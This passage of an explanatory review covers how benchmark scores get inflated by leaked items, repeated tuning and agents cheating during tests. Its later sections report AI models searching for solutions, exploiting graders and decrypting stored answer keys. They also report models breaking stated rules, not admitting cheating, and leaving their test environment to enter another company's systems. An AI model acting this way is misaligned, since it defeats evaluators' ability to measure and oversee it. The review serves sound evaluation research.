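The size of the effect depends mainly on how well the model would have done without the leak. Suppose a model solves a share $p$ of the items unaided and a share $q$ of those that leaked, and $c$ is the share that leaked. Its score is

$$p+c\,(q-p).$$

ERNIE's score on GSM8K works out to 86 + 0.80 × 6, or about 91%, so the leak of 80% of the items added about five points. Its score on GPQA works out to 50 + 0.35 × 26, or about 59%. Only 35% of the GPQA items leaked, but this added about nine points because the questions were hard enough for memory to make a difference. The leak can hardly have mattered on OpenBookQA, where ERNIE got 97% of the unrecited questions right.

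This calculation assumes that the recited questions were about as hard as the others. They may have been easier, for example if well-known questions appear on more web pages. The GPQA results give the assumption some support, since ERNIE scored 50% on the questions it didn't recite, close to the 48 to 51% that the other three models scored on the whole test. Comparing all four models on the same two groups of questions would be a better check.

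The way test questions appear in training also matters. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene mixed 60 benchmark questions into 1,200 training records and trained two small models on them for three passes. Compared with training on similar arithmetic without the questions, this increased the models' scoring advantage on the public wording over the rewrites by 2.0 points for SmolLM2-360M and 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, though the 4.3-point increase could have been chance. Neither model did much better on the 60 questions in the training data than on the 60 left out. Opoku and Banahene think the exposure taught the models the style of the whole question bank. If so, comparing leaked questions with unleaked ones will understate the effect.

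Exposure during training helps a model most when the prompt leaves out something the grader requires. A model that has to guess the name `edit_only` will almost certainly fail, however good it is at programming, but it can pass if it remembers Django's release notes. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training were more likely to succeed for this reason. Such exposure is also a likely explanation for how Claude Opus 5 passed most of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty.

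## Tuning to a public test without training on it

A benchmark score can become misleadingly high even if no test item enters the training data. A developer who can run the test at any time sees how each version of a model scores and keeps the changes that helped. The developer can also train the model on similar tasks, or try several set-ups and publish the best result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this kind of optimisation "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from training on the test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, also treats repeated scoring on the same test set and leaked data as separate problems.

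### The best of several scores

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would solve 80% of all tasks of some kind. On a test with 500 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The highest of the ten scores will usually be above 80% because some version gets lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of $k$ scores averages

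$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i s_i]=\mu+\sigma m_k,$$

where $\mu$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, $m_k$ is 1.54, so the best version scores about 2.8 points too high on average. For a hundred draws it is 2.51, and the excess is 4.5 points. On new items, the winning version would average 80% again.

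Versions of one model tend to fail the same items, which makes the excess smaller. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten versions scores only 0.9 points too high. Reruns of a single agent on the same items vary independently, so this reduction doesn't apply to them. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues consider typical, the best of ten runs exceeds the agent's average by 2.3 points.

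Readers can correct for this selection only if they know how many versions and set-ups the developer tried. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling. In the scores published by early September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Marie warns against taking this ranking at face value.

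### When each attempt depends on the last

Selection causes limited error if the developer settles on all $k$ candidates before seeing any scores. On a test of $n$ items, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 500 items, there is at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than 7.7 points for ten candidates, or 10.3 points for a thousand.

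The formula no longer applies if earlier scores influence later candidates, as they do when a developer tunes a model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the problem with an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Participants upload answers to a test whose key is secret, and the leaderboard shows their scores. On a yes-or-no test, the attacker uploads random answers many times and keeps the uploads that score at least 50%. The attacker then submits the majority answer among those uploads for each item.

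Each upload the attacker keeps tends to match the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 scored items and 1,000 random uploads, the final submission should score about 61%. On any other items it would score 50%, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject. The inflation grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ uploads and $n$ scored items.

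Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it is clearly better than the last one shown. Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the error rate of submission $t$ on the test, $R_{t-1}$ the error rate currently on display (infinite at the start), and $\eta$ a step size. The rule is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}[R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

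where $[x]_\eta$ means $x$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Suppose the step is 1 point and the display shows an error rate of 20%. After a submission with an error rate of 19.4%, the display still shows 20%, just as it would after one with 45%. A submission with 18.7% changes it to 19%.

The displayed error rate can drop only about $1/\eta$ times, and between drops the participant learns only that no submission was much better. This limits the number of submission sequences the feedback can produce, so the formula for candidates chosen in advance applies to all of them. With a suitable step size, the Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On a 4,000-item test, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the inflation from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard by about ten, but raises the bound on the Ladder's error by only 13%. Blum and Hardt also prove that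 no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for candidates chosen in advance.

A practical version of the Ladder sets its step size automatically, so that a submission counts as an improvement only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the item-by-item difference. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings stayed very close to Kaggle's own. The contest had already shown little overfitting, so this result mainly shows that restricting the feedback did little harm to an honest competition. A simulated attack, in which the Ladder's scores were only slightly too high, is better evidence that the method protects against overfitting.

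Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also depends on an organiser keeping the answers secret, but anyone can download GSM8K or SWE-bench and compute exact scores in private as often as they like.

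A developer could still restrict its own use of a test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout": analysts can examine the training set freely but can query a separate holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

For each query, Thresholdout compares the model's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 1 point plus random noise, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering queries.

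For example, if a model scores 83.0% on the training set and 82.6% on the holdout, the analyst will probably see 83.0%. If it scores 90% and 82%, the analyst will see a number near 82% and use one unit of the budget. The noise hides the effect of any single holdout item on the reported scores, so the analyst can't gradually work out which items the model got right.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items $n$, provided the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than $n^2$. But if the training and holdout items differ much in difficulty, even a model that hasn't overfitted will quickly reach that limit.

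### What a decade of reuse did to image benchmarks

These results describe the worst case, and a real research community might do much less damage to a test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had tuned models to for almost ten years. They repeated the original collection process, using the same sources and labelling instructions, to get 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

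Models spanning a decade of research all lost accuracy on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but their ranking hardly changed. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet. The rest had to come either from tuning to the old images or from the new images being harder.

Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages, because a single model's drop in accuracy could fit either explanation. The newest models lost the least, though they were the product of the most tuning and should have lost the most if tuning was to blame. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%.

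The difference between 3 and 11 points exaggerates the newer model's advantage, because a model near 100% has few borderline images to lose. To allow for this, Recht and colleagues give each image a difficulty and each model a skill, and use the normal curve to turn the gap between them into a probability of success. On that scale, both models lose almost exactly the same amount, about 0.45 standard deviations. This is what one would expect if the new images were harder for every model, and it gives no sign that the newer model's lead came from tuning.

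Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test's difficulty can change. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, using different rules for how often labellers had to have picked a picture as an example of its category for it to be included. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match it most closely, but 2.1 points higher on the version made up of the pictures labellers picked most often.

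This evidence counts against strong overfitting through reuse, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. To explain why the damage was limited, they suggest that researchers may have followed something like the Ladder, paying attention only to clear improvements, or that the models may have been so similar that there was little room to select one that scored well by luck.

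Language models may be less resistant than image models to tuning to a public test. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, while SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, which leaves about ten times as much random error to exploit. Image researchers also mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas language model developers can choose training data that suits the test.

### Practising for the kind of question

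In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training, which they call "training on the test task". Some developers add instructions and answers to the pre-training data, and some rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the training data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which ones led to better benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

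They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices, and fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy from guessing. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

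Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

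Equal practice might also have hidden real differences between the models, so the researchers tried to recreate the gap. They trained some of the older models on the practice data and compared them with the original versions. The trained versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the gap between the newer and older models. Giving both groups further practice removed this advantage. Models with more pre-training computation still scored higher after the practice, so it hadn't made all the models equal.

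Another experiment makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation. On the science test ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the evaluators scored each answer by the probability the model assigned it. The newer models did much better than older ones when the evaluators listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

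The proposed remedy is to train all models on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This suits a researcher who wants to know which model made better use of its pre-training, but most customers want to know how well a model works as delivered. They benefit from any task-specific training the developer gave it, at least on tasks of that kind. The remedy also requires access to train every model compared, so outsiders generally can't apply it to models that companies offer only as a service.

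A check for leaked items won't detect this kind of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to look for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. This comparison can find training tasks that reproduce a test item, but even if it found none, a model could still have been prepared for command-line tests.

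### Familiar tasks with altered requirements

If a model has learned a general skill from practice, small changes to a familiar task shouldn't affect its performance much. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, tests this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the software benchmark DeepSWE. One change requires filenames to be in lower case. Each altered task has a new reference solution and new tests.

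DeepSWE is a useful starting point because its answers are harder to find than those of SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the relevant public projects. The graders check a program's behaviour and don't require a particular implementation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a November replication in which two models attempted the original and altered versions of the 89 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. If each model's two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on each drop is at most about 13 points, and comparing the results task by task should narrow it. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain both drops.

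*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* takes the drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the original benchmark, but the altered tasks may just be harder. DeepSeek kept 82% of its original score and Kimi kept 81%. Drops of roughly this size would occur without any overfitting if the changes added a requirement that any model would miss about 18% of the time.

One control would be to run models that finished training before DeepSWE came out. If their scores drop as much on the altered tasks as the newer models' scores do, the altered tasks are probably harder. If their scores drop much less, the newer models' extra loss is evidence of tuning. The comparison should allow for the older models' lower starting scores, as Recht and colleagues' skill scale does.

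Random assignment would give a clearer answer. A benchmark's makers could write two versions of every task, publish one at random and hold back the other until developers have had time to tune their models. The two versions would be equally hard on average, so a consistently higher score on the published ones would have to come from exposure to them, through tuning or a leak.

Researchers could read the failed solutions to the existing tasks. A model that uses the original filenames despite the new instruction is probably following a habit from the familiar task. If it follows the instruction but makes a mistake elsewhere, the failure isn't evidence of that habit.

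## Models that find the answer or exploit the grader during the test

A model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, can raise its score during the test without doing the task. NIST distinguishes two ways to do this. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains information that reveals the solution, such as a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, the model submits work that scores well without doing what the evaluator wanted, such as a patch that disables a failing check instead of fixing the bug.

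Evaluators usually use "cheating" for both finding the answer during the test and exploiting the grader, without implying a motive. *Background*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure. A model that looks up an answer may have broken no rule, but its score no longer measures its ability to work the answer out.

Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two failures by whether an action gave the model information about the answer or changed how the grader evaluated the model's work. The failures need different remedies, because blocking internet access doesn't stop a grader from accepting an empty fix, and even a perfect grader gives full marks to a copied answer.

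### Why a clean benchmark can still give a bad run

A benchmark's makers can check at publication whether the answers are already public, but not what a future model will do in someone else's harness. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat whether a model acquired answers during a test as a property of that run, which only the evaluator who ran it can report. New questions offer no lasting protection, because a model with web access can find the answers as soon as somebody posts them.

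When CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, it gave agents internet access so that they could install software, and some used it to look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. CAISI later learned from other evaluators' published run records that those evaluators had been running the benchmark offline. The documentation didn't specify whether agents should have internet access.

A grader may also have a loophole from the day the benchmark is published, but the loophole affects a model's score only if that model finds and uses it.

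### Twenty-two models on one security benchmark

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can occur in an ordinary run of a public benchmark. Their company, Dreadnode, gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises from past hacking competitions. Solutions to many of these exercises are online, and the models had web search and a command line.

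Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt included an instruction to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Dreadnode audited all 1,518 runs. The analysis leaves out 23 of them because Grok 4.20 ended most of its runs under the standard prompt almost at once.

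A run counted as cheating if the model searched the web for the solution or looked for the flag inside its own test environment, even if it found nothing. The *pass rate* is the share of runs that produced the right flag, and the *solve rate* is the share that did so with no sign of cheating.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
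| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Runs that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the entire 15-point gap between the pass rate and the solve rate to cheating. They describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten passes involved no cheating.

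This goes too far as a claim about ability. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 passed 11 tasks, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. Both models could evidently solve many of the tasks on which they had looked for the answer, but the baseline solve rate didn't count those tasks as solved.

Models relied on cheating more for some tasks than for others. On frog-waf, a web security task, six models passed at baseline, and all six cheated. Under the severe prompt, six passed and five of them did so without cheating, so cheating was mostly unnecessary on this task. On partial-tenacity, a cryptography task, ten models passed at baseline, and all ten cheated. Only three passed under the severe prompt, and all three cheated, so nearly all the models were unable to solve this task without cheating.

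A fairer estimate of the inflation compares the baseline pass rate with the solve rates under the two instructions, which gives 5.5 to 7.1 points. This could be too low if the audit missed some cheating among the "clean" passes, or too high if the threats also deterred legitimate work. Under the severe prompt, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 didn't cheat at all but passed only 14 tasks.

The instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt. Runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which a model searched its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. In eight runs across the two conditions with instructions, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

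Results for individual models are much less certain than these totals, because each model had only one run per task and prompt. When no cheating occurred under either of two prompts, the outcome still differed between them 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from a change of four tasks or fewer.

A model's cheating rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the test set-up. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on AISI's own security tasks attempted to cheat, and cheating showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate in those tests as 14.1%. In the Dreadnode study, the same model's rate was 56.5% at baseline and 8.7% under the severe prompt.

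### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench had suggested that cheating was a minor problem. CAISI reported it in 0.3% of logs in late 2025, and a study called Meerkat reported 3.4% in April 2026.

These numbers have different denominators. CAISI's 0.3% is the share of all runs that succeeded through cheating. The nearest equivalent in Dreadnode's baseline is 78 of 506 runs, or 15.4%. Meerkat's figure is 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, which is comparable to Dreadnode's 37.1%. Even with matching denominators, Dreadnode's rates are about 50 times CAISI's and about 11 times Meerkat's.

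The models tested account for some of this. CAISI searched old logs and found only two models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, that had used online solutions to solve Cybench tasks. Both were among the newest models at the time. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model named in both studies. CAISI found no successful cheating by it, and Dreadnode found no attempts under any prompt. But it passed only two of its 69 Dreadnode runs, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

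CAISI's agents could reach the web only by writing commands or Python code, whereas Dreadnode supplied tools for searching the web and reading pages. Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain CAISI's result, because its Cybench prompt at the time had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs.

The detection methods probably matter a great deal too. CAISI counted a case only if the model succeeded because of the cheating and a person confirmed it. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the model searched for the solution at any point, whether or not the search helped. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, all the models it checked had tried to guess flags, though Dreadnode's rules don't treat guessing as cheating. Nobody has applied both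 sets of rules to the same logs, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

### When the test requires the web

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Evaluators can't run it offline because it tests the ability to search the web.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally gave a score of 86.81% for a set-up in which several agents worked together. An improved detection system later flagged 11 answers that came from leaked benchmark material. In two cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model suspected that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and decrypted the stored answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. (Recognising a test raises other problems when the test is about safety, but here it simply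 led to the answer key.)

Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran the 11 questions again. The model got eight of them right, so the score fell only to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers, but Anthropic reports that only five remained correct, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Both corrections are small compared with the effects of harness and chance described earlier, but they cover only the cases that Anthropic detected, all of which its original system had missed. The set-up also mattered, as the improved system flagged three additional answers for Opus 4.6 with a single agent instead of several.

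### Graders that accept no work at all

The highest rate in CAISI's audit, 4.8% of logs, came from grader gaming on its internal version of CVE-Bench. On this benchmark, models have to exploit a specified software vulnerability, and the grader checks for a particular effect on the target machine. In those logs, a model produced the effect without using the specified vulnerability. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

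*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit eight well-known agent benchmarks. The agent scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

This tested graders and how well harnesses isolate them from the agent, but it doesn't show how often a model would exploit them when asked to do the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the Berkeley agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas CAISI found successful grader gaming in only 0.2% of its logs from that benchmark. Both results can be right because CAISI measured how often models fooled the grader, not how far it can be fooled.

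The rate can be far higher in other settings. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in 2025 that models exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite but in over 30% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (cited in Kouremetis et al.). Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

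Benchmark makers can run a similar audit before publication by submitting work that solves nothing and checking that it scores zero. A higher score proves that the grader has a flaw, but a score of zero doesn't rule out flaws that a more capable model may find.

### Isolation

The most direct precaution is to keep answers and scoring files out of the model's reach. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that it now runs coding tests fully offline and limits internet access in security tests to software installation and a list of approved websites.

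Isolating a model from the internet makes a test less realistic. The models in CAISI's logs mostly used the internet to install software, and some consulted documentation, as a human programmer would. Blocking these uses could make a model look less able than it would be in practice.

Blocking the web also doesn't remove answers that are already in the test environment. CAISI found a solution in one of its own Cybench configuration files. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, flagged 18 to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro because the model had exploited the project's stored version history. The evaluator has to remove such material before the run.

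The SWE-bench harness restores the original tests before scoring, so every attempt in CAISI's logs to alter them failed. Evaluators can also add checks hidden from the model, which catch programs written to produce only the values in the visible tests.

Isolation can fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had left their test environment and entered another company's systems while pursuing a benchmark score. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to monitor the test environment's boundary separately, because a model that has crossed it may also have altered the record of its run.

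They don't accept instructions in the prompt as a safeguard, because the test's integrity would then depend on the model obeying them. CAISI nevertheless recommends setting clear rules and enforcing them. Without clear rules, a model that keeps to the spirit of the task can score lower than one that doesn't, and the benchmark partly measures how each model interprets ambiguous instructions.

### Reading the run records

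A run record, or transcript, contains the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Reading every record by hand is often impractical, so evaluators use other models to search the records. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several reviewer models receive a list of known forms of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5.

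Checks for cheating often produce false positives in capture-the-flag exercises because a legitimate solution also ends with the model reading a hidden flag. A command that reads the flag is cheating if it runs in the model's own environment, but it can be the intended solution if the model sends it to the target machine. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution for comparison.

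False negatives are harder to find. Dreadnode's reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often missed signs of cheating in records of more than 100 messages, and the average record had about 111. Dreadnode therefore added a program that searches every record for suspicious commands and queries, had the reviewer reconsider any disagreement, and left unresolved cases to a person. Dreadnode didn't separately measure the reviewer's accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested and had the second-lowest cheating rate overall. The program and the human checks limit any favouritism, but a reviewer from outside the study would have been better.

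Even a fairly accurate reviewer can badly misstate a low rate. If 0.3% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, a reviewer that catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of the clean runs will flag 27 real cases and about 100 false ones. The measured rate will be 1.3%, more than four times the true rate. If 33% of the runs involve cheating, the same reviewer will flag about 30%. CAISI's rare cases therefore needed human confirmation much more than Dreadnode's overall rate did.

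In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI treats its automated counts of cheating as lower bounds and reviews records by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

### How to score a run that involved cheating

A model's score depends on how the evaluator treats runs in which it finds cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

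METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

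Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating, which the run can't show. In Dreadnode's baseline data, the solve rate would be 26.1% if every run with cheating would otherwise have failed, and 59.1% if every one would otherwise have succeeded. Rerunning the affected tasks with the cheating route blocked, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, measures how the model performs without it.

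Where reruns are too expensive, Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to publish the solve rate beside the pass rate. Readers can then at least see how much of a score depends on this choice, provided the evaluator also describes how the review worked. Without that description, they can't tell whether a solve rate equal to the pass rate means that no model cheated or that the reviewer missed the cheating.

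Few developers and evaluators publish enough to show whether a model found the answers or exploited the grader during a test. Kouremetis and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all describe security tests in their model documentation, but none reports auditing the results for cheating. In Angulo and colleagues' survey of releases and evaluation papers, 21 documents covered systems that could have obtained answers during the test. Eight of these mentioned some precaution against this, and only one described it fully.

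## Secret, renewed and generated test sets

Audits find leaks, tuning and cheating only after these have distorted a score. Benchmark makers can also try to prevent them by marking or encrypting the test files, keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly, generating new ones, or using problems that nobody has solved. Some of these precautions make it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

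### Canary strings and encrypted files

A *canary string* is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file. The code is very unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance, so a developer can search the training data for it and delete every document that contains it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks from 2022. Many later benchmarks have canary strings that include the BIG-bench code, so that one search would find them all.

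This works only if people who copy or discuss the questions also copy the code, and if developers then filter for it. Both steps are voluntary. According to the post, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and three Claude models, most recently Opus 4.5, could all reproduce the BIG-bench code.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from this that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the code also appears in blog posts and discussions about benchmarks, where a model could have learned it. If a model can reproduce the code, its developer didn't delete every document containing it from the training data, but those documents may not have contained the test questions.

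Google confirmed that it doesn't filter for canary strings and searches for the text of known benchmarks instead. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this is weaker, because the search misses any benchmark that Google forgot to list. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it removes a copied question whether or not the canary string was copied too. The two filters miss different documents, and the commenter would prefer to use both. A discussion that reveals an answer without repeating the question or the canary string would get past both.

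Test makers can encrypt a test before publishing it so that programs that gather text from the web don't accidentally collect it in readable form. But they must also publish the key so that others can run the test, and a developer can use it to decrypt the questions and train on them. An agent can also use the key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did to decrypt the stored answers to BrowseComp.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists a third measure of this kind, which is to demand that model providers guarantee they will exclude the test from training. All three measures rely on goodwill, but they don't reduce repeatability, since everyone still has the whole test.

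### Who keeps the key

With a held-out test set, one organisation keeps the questions and answers secret, runs the test and publishes the scores. M-GATE, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, works this way, with a public leaderboard and a few sample items.

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that native speakers might contest some of their grammar judgements in Quechua and Guarani, but an outside linguist can't look up which sentences those are. FrontierMath had been in use for a year and a half when Epoch AI, after reviewing the problems, corrected or removed 42% of them.

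Control of a secret test set can be split between its developer and an AI company, as it is with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch can test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and didn't receive it until after the benchmark's launch, shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch admits that it should have been more open with them.

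At first OpenAI had all the solutions to Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch was still finalising a holdout set for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the answers. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them before the corrections of June 2026. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described OpenAI's promise not to train on the material as a verbal agreement.

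The holdout makes it possible to check whether access helped. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch notes that the difference isn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that access didn't help. With only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with a 25-point one.

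On the hardest tier, the difference went the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 18% and 50% for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro and concludes that there is no evidence of overfitting. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems may be easier. If they are, the difference in difficulty could hide a real advantage on the problems OpenAI had. Scores for other developers' models on the same two groups would help test this, because those developers never had the solutions and any gap in their scores would reflect difficulty.

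Even if a problem is kept secret, its solution may already be in older literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

#### Running and checking a secret test

Most developers offer their models as an online service, so testing one means sending the secret questions to the company that runs it. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through a different company, Fireworks, citing "data security". Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch could finish only a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers, which made the score less precise.

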